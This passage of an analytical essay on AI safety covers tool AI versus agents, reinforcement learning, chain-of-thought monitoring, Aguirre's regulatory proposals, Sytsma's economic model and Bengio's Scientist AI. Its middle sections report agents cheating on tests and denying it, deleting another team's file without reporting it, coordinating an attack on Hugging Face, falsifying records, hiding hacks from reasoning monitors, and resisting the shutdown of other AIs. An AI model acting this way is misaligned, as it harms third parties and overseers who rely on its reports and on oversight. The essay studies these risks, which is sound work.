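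He predicted that the fastest way to better agents would be to train them end to end on complicated, game-like environments that reward long-term planning. People would still call these systems language model agents, but the systems would no longer break their work into simple pieces that a person could check. He also expected that as models improved, their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to their thinking, and more of that thinking would happen inside the model. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if the aim was to keep it under control.

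Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing small programs, as a counterexample to the claim about scaffolds. Voyager's creators found that it played worse when they removed parts of its scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve such a problem mostly with reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding.

Christiano answered that he had meant to discuss better scaffolds, which do little to help anyone train agents end to end. He then offered three predictions to bet on. He expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and those it reaches by reasoning in writing or using tools to keep widening. He expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of training on human ratings, the method that had made ChatGPT polite and helpful. He also predicted that even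 models trained end to end would keep using tools made for people and steps that are at least superficially readable.

Another participant asked why developers should not rely on readable reasoning, if it was safer, and avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Christiano doubted that this would be competitive. He preferred to have an overseer judge each proposed action before anyone sees its consequences, and to reward the model according to that judgement. If the overseer recognises an action as a trick, the model is not rewarded for it, even if the trick would have worked. But he thought there was a good chance that this approach would also be uncompetitive, and that developers would have to find a careful way to reward outcomes.

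### Reinforcement learning returns

Developers had largely settled that question by the end of 2024. In September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, and in December it announced a stronger successor, o3. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models mainly by checking whether their final answers were right. Other developers soon built their own reasoning models and trained them on longer tasks that involved software tools.

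*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from December 2024, explains why reinforcement learning worried people who had trusted language models. A model that only predicts human text has little pressure to surpass people and no reason to plan ahead. Training on outcomes rewards planning, along with any text that leads to a right answer, even if the text doesn't describe how the model got there. A footnote adds that the author had perhaps been too optimistic about how much commercial effort would go into building better systems around existing models. The essay's argument and Christiano's both depended on that effort displacing work on more dangerous AI. Companies did build elaborate systems around their models, but they improved the models at the same time.

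One critic of the essay preferred to reach any given level of ability with a weaker text generator and more reinforcement learning, because more of the thinking would then happen in writing, but agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a particular model makes it riskier. The essay's author replied that holding ability fixed begs the question, since the first priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all. Christiano's argument has the same weakness. His agents may well be safer at a given level of ability, but this helps only if developers stop there or at least get there no sooner.

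Language models made the return of reinforcement learning possible. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step one option in ten is right. An agent that chooses at random completes the task once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so training has practically no successes to reinforce. If a language model picks the right option 80 percent of the time, it completes the task with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about once in 87 attempts. A few thousand attempts then yield dozens of successes, which is enough for training to begin. This hypothetical example illustrates why Karpathy's web agents learned nothing in 2016, while similar agents built on language models learned a decade later.

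Language models held back one kind of reinforcement learning for about five years, then made a more capable kind practical. Developers added this riskier method to the assistants and coding agents they already sold, rather than releasing it as a rival product, so customers who had chosen the safer product received the riskier method with the next upgrade. Some researchers want to go further. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, has founded a company to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

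Habryka was right about the direction of training, and Christiano was wrong that it would matter only marginally. But Christiano correctly predicted that written reasoning and tools would become more important, and he was largely right that reinforcement learning would leave the reasoning at least superficially readable. The reasoning was less readable in DeepSeek's first version, which was trained on outcomes alone and sometimes mixed languages in the middle of a thought. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

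### How often agents cheat

Christiano's forecast that serious reward hacking would come late has been less accurate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of cybersecurity tests had cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, notes that most of them would not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules of the test or went outside its scope, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking a system that was not the target. In one case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code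 that contacted services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

Ordinary office work also gives agents opportunities to cheat. The security company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and in 8.0 and 18.6 percent for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The worst rate Faisal reports is 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

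Reinforcement learning is now standard among leading developers, so a spread this wide in cheating rates suggests that it does not by itself determine how often an agent cheats. The UK institute likewise attributed much of the cheating to how developers train their models, including the training meant to make them behave, and not only to how capable the models are. These findings are encouraging for anyone who hopes that customers will favour well-behaved agents. A company has an obvious reason to switch supplier if its agent deletes other people's files, but much less reason to care about cheating it never notices. A low cheating rate in 25 known scenarios is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in unusual ones.

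Users have also reported misbehavior by agents, though nobody has verified the reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness. It rated 121 of the incidents as severe, meaning that they did critical or irreversible harm.

Cheating in training, known as reward hacking, may also lead to other bad behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments. Around the time it began to cheat successfully, its scores worsened on all six of their measures of misaligned behaviour, including measures unrelated to passing tests.

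Christiano saw dividing up a task as a source of safety, because the pieces would communicate in language that people can read. Other agents can also read it, which adds another difficulty when agents work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with six models and about 20,000 agents, to test what happens when agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

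Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

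Explicitly telling agents that passing the tests is enough may encourage them to cheat, so the 33 percent figure does not estimate how often agents cheat at work. The comparisons are more informative because the agents in each one differed only in what they had seen. These comparisons suggest that a developer cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its members one at a time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

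The most serious known case of reward hacking occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

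Several of Christiano's expectations failed here. He had thought that a language model's sense of what people find acceptable would block an unacceptable sub-plan. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway, though at least one declined on the grounds that the plan was malicious. Some agents also risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group, which one would not predict if each agent were chasing only its own reward.

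The cause is less certain. Agents that keep trying to get a passing score on an impossible task look like the product of training on outcomes, but the investigation did not trace the behaviour to particular training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. The persistence may have come partly from something else, such as the instructions or the large number of agents.

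The case is also the best evidence that readable reasoning is useful to investigators. METR's investigators, with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, could use about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning to reconstruct who coordinated the work, what the agents believed about the scoring and why they joined the attack. Some of those beliefs were false, and investigators might never have guessed them from the agents' commands alone. They could not have done the same with OpenAI Five, because its "reasoning" consisted of numbers inside a network.

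But the transcripts were read afterwards, and they were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents being investigated had also looked for ways to falsify their records, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

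### Reasoning that people can still read

The remaining safety advantage depends mostly on whether the written reasoning continues to reflect the model's actual reasoning closely enough to be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several laboratories and universities, calls monitoring this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. A monitor can catch an intention to misbehave, though it will miss some cases, and the paper asks developers to consider how their decisions might make monitoring less effective. The UK institute's tests confirm that monitoring misses cases, since its researchers could not identify all of the cheating by reading the models' reasoning. Anthropic also uses reasoning transcripts as evidence about why a model misbehaved, but treats them cautiously because they may not show how the model actually reasoned.

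Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed an existing run in which training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

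Those percentages understate the change for anyone relying on a monitor. The model learned to talk less about shortcuts without learning to take fewer. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 go unmentioned. If hacking rose in line with the signs of it, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned, which is four times as many.

The run was small and contributed to no released model. Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and there the mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Christiano's view, because rewarding outcomes does not by itself seem to remove the evidence from the written reasoning, at least over a run of that length. Developers can choose not to train on the reasoning itself, which does remove the evidence, but a company that saw embarrassing thoughts in its product's reasoning would be tempted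 to train them away.

A model might also hide its thoughts without any such training if it can control what it writes. Cheng points to a benchmark for this ability on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist.

Models have kept reasoning in writing for a technical reason. In a later exchange under Christiano's post, one commenter pointed to experiments in which language models could not reliably combine two or three facts internally but did so easily when they wrote out the steps. A model of this design therefore has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, whether or not anyone wants to read it. Habryka replied that this holds only at the limit of a model's abilities, and that models solve easier problems without any visible reasoning. Both points can be correct, in which case the reasoning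 on the hardest tasks stays readable while the range of tasks a model can do silently keeps growing.

A change in design could remove even that protection. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. According to a summary in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), the technique lets the model work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Recurrent depth generally means passing information through the same layers of a network several times before producing the next word, so that more of the work happens in numbers and less in text. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. He added that OpenAI itself had admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

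OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, one of which has the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan has published. If these models do reason partly out of sight, a customer comparing products would see a very capable agent that is rarely caught cheating, and would have little reason to pay more for one whose reasoning is easier to read. Readable reasoning mostly benefits investigators and people whom an agent might harm, such as the staff of Hugging Face, who were not OpenAI's customers in that test. Buyers can push developers to reduce the cheating that buyers notice, but developers will probably preserve the readability that Christiano valued only if they have reasons other than sales.

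## Tool AI in place of AGI, and what it would cost the economy

Governments could give developers those other reasons by law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) asks governments to do so before anyone builds AGI. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wants people to build powerful tools instead of AGI or superintelligence.

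### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at cognitive work). He argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that matched the best people on all three could replace them outright. He wants to keep that combination off limits.

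Keep The Future Human's *Chapter 9* gives examples of the AI systems that would remain without AGI. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. A small language model is general but not very capable, and it doesn't act by itself. AlphaGo is extremely good at a single game. Systems that combine two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) have more uses and carry more risk, so Aguirre expects them to need a lot of management. He doesn't call any of these systems harmless, and he compares a risky tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

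Aguirre's definition of a tool is looser than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky would have called the bidding bot an agent because it acts without asking anyone, but Aguirre counts it as a tool because it can do so little else. The looser definition partly avoids Gwern's argument that customers prefer agents, since they could still have them for narrow jobs. It is harder to apply to a 2026 coding agent, which is fairly general, very capable and able to work alone for long stretches. Aguirre asks for enormous care with anything close to the threshold, and the leading developers' main products are now close to it.

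For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what they can do. Each guarantee would include a probability of failure and a justification for that number, which engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to supply. One way to get such a guarantee is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 programmers could do this for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hoped that proof-writing AI would extend the method to much larger programs.

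He thinks that tools could deliver almost everything people hope to get from AGI. Human physicists already do physics, he points out, and biologists and chemists with better tools could speed up medicine a great deal. He concedes that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. But he argues that people could still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone would then share the benefits, whereas nobody could undo a disaster. The exceptions are people who are old or seriously ill today, who might not live to see those benefits.

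Tools also bring dangers. They could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, impersonate people on a huge scale, and put many people out of work even without AGI. Aguirre thinks decent institutions can probably manage these dangers, as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025.

### Law first, tools second

Aguirre's version of the substitution argument relies first on governments, whereas most versions rely on customers. In *Chapter 8* (2025) he argues that the competitive pressure towards AGI makes it very difficult for anyone to stop alone. Governments would have to stop companies, and would then need agreements to stop one another. Once the law rules out ever-larger models, he expects companies to invest in making smaller ones better, more varied and more specialised. In his plan, having these tools makes the ban easier to accept.

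He would regulate AI mainly through computing power. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by only a handful of companies. Governments would first require developers to measure and report how much computation they use. They would then cap the computation used to train a model, which limits how capable it becomes, and the computation used to run one, which limits how fast it works.

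Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium, with the advantage that chips can contain locks. Many phones already have hardware that blocks unapproved operating systems. Similar features in AI chips could let a regulator

- confirm where a chip is, and switch it off if it is in the wrong place;
- allow it to connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster;
- license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until the regulator renews the licence;
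- set a maximum speed at which a model can run.

The liability rules come closest to the substitution argument. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get safe harbours from it. The trading firm in the earlier example had reason to prefer an agent as long as other people paid for its mistakes. Under strict liability, the people who build and sell the agent would pay instead, and they would pass the cost on in its price. The tool would then be the better choice wherever decisions are slow enough for a person to check.

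Liability does little to deter the largest harms. A company worth \$1 trillion cannot pay for \$50 trillion of damage, so any loss beyond the first trillion does not affect its calculations. Caps on computation suit this problem better, but they weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would eventually cover machines that many organisations own.

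A company can also avoid a national ban by moving abroad. Aguirre would therefore leave outright bans to international agreements and the management of ordinary AI to individual countries. He says countries can start with oversight and liability at home while they negotiate.

### Tegmark's case against racing

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expects more of governments acting alone. In 2024 he argued against the United States racing China to AGI. He calls this a suicide race, rather than an arms race that one side can win, because if nobody can control AGI, both countries lose as soon as either builds it. In his view, a government that understood this would act out of self-interest to stop its own companies from building AGI, whatever its rival did. The two governments would then share an interest in stopping everyone else.

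Tegmark would regulate AI domestically like aircraft and medicines, requiring companies to show that a product is safe before they release it. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so a system without strong quantitative evidence of control would fail the standard. This makes tool AI safe by definition, but leaves open which real systems would qualify. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, probably would, but a general assistant might not, even though many more customers want one.

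Tegmark's argument also depends on what leaders believe. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of losing control of AGI, but fears a rival's AGI nearly as much as losing control, may decide to race anyway. It could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly continuing a military project.

### Aguirre's later essays and Microsoft's draft code

In 2026 Aguirre widened his case in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed that May in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The series covers races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, which he thinks concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives. He again recommends purpose-built tools under human control, along with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

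A system can compete in the races for attention and attachment without being close to AGI. A companion chatbot needs neither autonomy nor superhuman skill to keep lonely people talking. The 2025 essay had already listed addictive AI content among the risks of tools that society would need to manage. Someone who worries as much about attachment as about loss of control would not necessarily see a shift in investment from agents to companions as progress.

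In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, though no law required it. According to THE Journal, a technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Agents that obeyed the second requirement would have given up on the impossible tests that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

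Microsoft proposes to sell a product that will sometimes do less than a rival's, but the draft is weak evidence of displacement so far. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft has also long sold access to OpenAI's models, so customers who found Microsoft's own models too cautious could switch to OpenAI's without changing supplier.

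### Tool World and Agent World

Aguirre says people may lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. An economic model built by Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggests they could lose much more. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Sytsma presents the model as a contribution to the dispute between people like Tegmark, who favour controllable tools, and Gwern, who thinks agents outperform them.

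The model follows two imaginary economies from 2025, when they are identical, to 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI agents work at least as well as people, can replace them completely and can multiply. Sytsma uses the two worlds to mark the ends of a range and does not predict either one.

In Tool World, output $Y$ depends on physical capital $K$, such as machines and buildings, on the number of human workers $L$, and on the level of technology $A$, which makes each worker more productive:

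$$Y = K^{0.35} \times (A \times L)^{0.65}$$

In Agent World, $N$ AI agents join the workforce, and each does the work of $\omega$ people, where $\omega$ is between 1 and 10:

$$Y = K^{0.35} \times (A \times (L + \omega N))^{0.65}$$

If the agents together do as much work as all the people, the amount of labour doubles. Output then rises by about 57 percent, because $2^{0.65}$ is about 1.57, and rises further as the richer economy invests in more machines.

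The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys. Sytsma lets spending on hardware range from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP and assumes that its price falls by 15 percent a year, to about 4 percent of the 2025 price by 2045. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports. This is a simple way to represent agents helping to build more agents.

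Technology improves through research. With $H$ human researchers and $M$ AI researchers, total research effort is

$$R_{\text{tool}} = (1 + t) \times H \qquad\qquad R_{\text{agent}} = H + a \times M$$

Here $t$ is the boost a human researcher gets from AI tools, between 0.1 and 0.9, and $a$ is the number of human researchers one AI researcher is worth, between 1 and 20.

More research makes technology improve faster, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Sytsma's model bases the size of this effect on past data, and in it the same number of researchers produces roughly 30 percent less growth once the level of technology has doubled. An economy therefore needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. The number of human researchers in the model grows by only about 2.4 percent a year, while the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as society can pay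 for the hardware.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, a computer picked a random value from the range for each uncertain quantity and calculated both economies year by year. The spread of results showed how much the outcome depends on the guesses.

### The size of the gap

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
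|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it is on average about 3.6 times as large.

That last figure is a poor guide to a typical run. An economy that grows by 5.8 percent a year for 20 years ends up about 2.1 times as large as one that grows by 2.0 percent. The average ratio is much higher because in a few runs Agent World's economy grows explosively and ends up far larger than Tool World's, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. At the median growth rates, Agent World ends up about 1.65 times as large, which is roughly the ratio of American to British income per person at market exchange rates.

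The gap also takes 10 to 15 years to open in most runs, and it depends on handing most research over to AI. Growth rises only a little when agents make up less than a quarter of the researchers, but when they make up at least 90 percent, annual growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World.

Tool World wins in about 2 percent of runs, by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma explains that these runs have little computing hardware and inefficient agents. Tool World can probably win them because, in the research equations, AI tools boost its researchers but not the human researchers in Agent World, so Agent World does less research when it has very few agents. If Agent World's researchers could use the tools too, Tool World would presumably win even less often, as one would expect from Gwern's proof.

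Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for the lost output. For a planner who cares little about risk, it would have to be worth 2.8 times one year's GDP, or 23 percent of the value of Tool World's output. For a planner who cares a lot about risk, it would have to be worth only 1.2 times one year's GDP, or 10 percent of the value of that output, because Agent World's results are so uncertain. Both GDP multiples are totals for the whole period.

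These sums look small beside an economy 3.6 times as large because most of the gap in output comes late, and Sytsma discounts future output by 8 percent a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the compensation would have to be between 2.4 and 7.7 times one year's GDP.

### What the assumptions decide

Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising. He defined Tool World so that human population growth limits it, and he removed that limit in Agent World.

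Tool World is also slow because its tools help only researchers. An accountant or nurse in the model does not work faster with AI and benefits only when research improves the technology that everyone uses. Yet people buy many AI tools for ordinary work, and Sytsma cites estimates that such tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations. If they made every worker 30 percent more productive, output would rise by about 19 percent under the model's production equation, before any extra investment. That is about six times the 3 percent that Tool World gains from AI in the simulations.

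Aguirre's proposal is also less strict than Tool World. He would allow autonomous systems for narrow jobs, so a machine could drive a lorry or run laboratory tests with nobody supervising each step. Sytsma's model includes AI that does a whole job by itself only in Agent World. The model therefore probably overestimates the economic cost of Aguirre's proposal, although his caps on computation might slow growth in ways that Sytsma did not study.

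Agent World's assumptions strongly favour agents. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents work reliably for people and never cause a disaster. He also assumes that workers who lose their jobs quickly find other useful work, and that an AI agent can take over any job completely. Studies of current AI suggest that people and AI often work best together. If that remains true, the human workforce will still limit growth, and Agent World will grow much more slowly than in the simulations. Sytsma describes his results as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

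The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can support and on how much of GDP society spends on computing. Sytsma describes his evidence for the first as highly speculative, and the top of his range for it is a thousand times the bottom. He rates the evidence for the second as weak. The averages of 3.8 percentage points and 3.6 times therefore depend heavily on the ranges he chose. It is much safer to conclude that agents would bring faster growth if they worked as he assumes.

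### Adding a chance of catastrophe

Sytsma leaves catastrophe out of the model, but his compensation figures make it possible to add one. Let the value of Tool World's output be 1. Agent World is then worth $1 + b$ if all goes well, where $b$ is the compensation as a share of Tool World's output. Suppose that Agent World also has a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that leaves output worth only $x$. A planner has no preference between the two worlds when

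$$(1-p) \times u(1+b) + p \times u(x) = u(1)$$

The function $u$ describes how much the planner values a given amount of output, and its shape depends on the planner's aversion to risk. At a risk aversion of 1, for example, $u$ is the natural logarithm, so losing half of one's output is equally bad however much one starts with. Sytsma's figure for $b$ at that level is 0.21. If a catastrophe destroys 90 percent of output, $x$ is 0.1, and the break-even probability is 0.19 / (0.19 + 2.30), or 7.6 percent. The same calculation for other cases gives these results:

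| Risk aversion | Agent World's advantage, $b$ | Break-even chance if 10% of output survives | Break-even chance if 1% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 21% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.15% |

At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, only the least risk-averse planner in the table would still choose Agent World. If nothing survived the catastrophe, planners with a risk aversion of 1 or more would refuse even the smallest chance of it, because zero output is infinitely bad in their formula.

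The calculation assumes no risk of catastrophe in Tool World, which favors Tool World, but it counts deaths only as lost output, which makes Agent World look better than it should. A longer time horizon would raise both the value of the extra growth and the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Sytsma considers the bar for choosing tools fairly low, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more than one or two years of GDP.

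### Why buyers would still choose agents

A planner who weighs the benefits and risks for everyone could reasonably choose Tool World, but an employer compares what a tool and an agent are worth to the business. If an employee costs \$80,000 a year, a tool that makes the employee 30 percent more productive is worth about \$24,000 a year to the employer. An agent that does the whole job is worth up to \$80,000. The tool would have to more than double the employee's output to be worth more than the agent. Aguirre says this is why companies want AGI, since replacing workers could bring them a significant fraction of the world's \$100 trillion annual output.

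Employers that buy AI bear so little of the risk of catastrophe that, unless the law intervenes, they will choose tools only for jobs where agents are too expensive or unreliable. Those jobs will become fewer if agents improve as they do in Agent World.

In the simulations, an economy that stays with tools gives up little in the first decade, so tools might compete well while agents are still weak. The disadvantage of tools becomes large only when agents can do most human work, which is also when Aguirre and Tegmark would consider agents most dangerous. Voluntary displacement would therefore be weakest when it mattered most. The temptation to hurry would also be strong. Sytsma estimates that starting self-replication a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run.

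Better tools could narrow the gap. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much AI research goes into replacing workers and too little into helping them. They blame economic incentives and the intellectual culture of computer science, and they think some of the more ambitious attempts to automate all work are deeply unpromising. If they are right, today's tools are weaker than they could be, and Sytsma's estimates of what tools can do partly reflect that neglect. More research on tools would make them better substitutes, though some of it would improve agents too.

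Aguirre's caps would affect the economic incentive more directly, because the two most important quantities in Sytsma's model both concern computing. An effective cap would limit the number of agents, and so limit most of the extra growth that makes them attractive. But as hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved, a company or country would gain more by breaking the cap.

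## Scientist AI: a non-agentic design that turned towards agents

Tools would compete better with agents if they were just as intelligent, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they could be. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

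That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a Scientist AI. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) described Scientist AI as non-agentic and as an alternative to "today's uncontrolled agentic AI systems". By the following spring, Bengio was also designing an agent.

He wants a new training method because he thinks both stages of current training give AI systems goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues, much as Gwern does, that a model trained on human writing also imitates the goals of the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning can then reward flattery and cheating.

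In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some models had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Protecting another system brings a model no obvious reward, so he suspects that the behavior comes from imitating people. He also dislikes the second stage, reinforcement learning, and once showed a meeting of researchers in that field a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil".

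### Separating claims from facts

The core of Scientist AI, which LawZero calls the Predictor, would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of predicting the next word. Developers could train it on much the same text, but software would first sort the text into two kinds of record:

- A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source, place and date. Most text falls into this group.
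- A factual observation records something with strong independent support, such as a measurement, a proved theorem or the output of a computer program.

Verified facts are scarce in psychology and politics, where people would most like honest answers. The method therefore also uses latent variables, which are statements whose truth the Predictor has to judge indirectly. If the data shows that somebody claimed X, the Predictor must give a probability for X itself as part of explaining why the person made the claim. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further explanations in ordinary language, such as the speaker's motives. The Predictor rates these too, and training favours explanations that fit the data and one another.

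The verified facts mainly teach the Predictor a format. After training on many theorems and program outputs written as facts, it should treat a question in that format as a question about the world, even one about politics. Bengio told Wiblin that the method would not work without the verified facts.

The method assumes that a format learned from mathematics will carry over to psychology. This is unproven, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the fullest account of the method, that experiments must check it. If the format does not carry over, Bengio expects the Predictor to give answers close to "I don't know" instead of confident falsehoods. That would be safe, but customers would not pay much for a Predictor that gave such answers.

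The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given some starting assumptions and all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend only on those inputs and its own limitations, and not on the effects those answers might have.

### One statement, step by step

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the sorting with a claim from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary language model trained on that page becomes slightly more likely to produce those words in a similar context. Scientist AI would store the claim with the words "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" in front of it, so the record is true even if the claim is false.

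The Predictor then has to judge the claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upward. Bayes' rule describes how much the record should change its estimate:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of seeing the record if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of seeing the record if the claim is false}}$$

Suppose the rest of the data puts the odds of a flat Earth at one in a billion, and the record is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true. The record then raises the odds to one in 100 million. If each repetition by another member counted as fresh evidence, ten such records would bring the Predictor's odds to ten to one in favour of a flat Earth.

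The Explainer prevents this by generating the hypothesis that the writers belong to a group that shares a false belief. Members of such a group would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the fraction in the formula is close to one for each further record, and the odds hardly change.

Wiblin objected that current language models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed that they do, unless they are playing the part of a believer. He expects Scientist AI to differ more from current models on errors that most people share, such as common prejudices, which he says current models reproduce.

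### Training without regard to consequences

Separating claims from facts is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating human goals. Bengio relies on a rule called consequence invariance to keep it from acquiring goals through rewards. Developers can score the Predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but never on what happens after people use its answers. They must not even choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. They can still record the effects of its answers in the data for a later model, which would have to explain them like any other event.

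Bengio compares Scientist AI to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will respond to it foolishly. He contrasts this with older ideas for an "oracle", a question-answering AI that earns rewards for accurate predictions. Such a system might lie now to get more computing power later, or try to make the world simpler and easier to predict, for instance by killing everyone.

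A forecast can also influence events without any such motive. If voters trust an AI system's election forecast, they might elect whichever candidate it predicts will win, so either answer would come true. In Bengio's design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each answer. Ordinary software then chooses which answer to release, if any, using rules that people can inspect.

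### What the safety case proves

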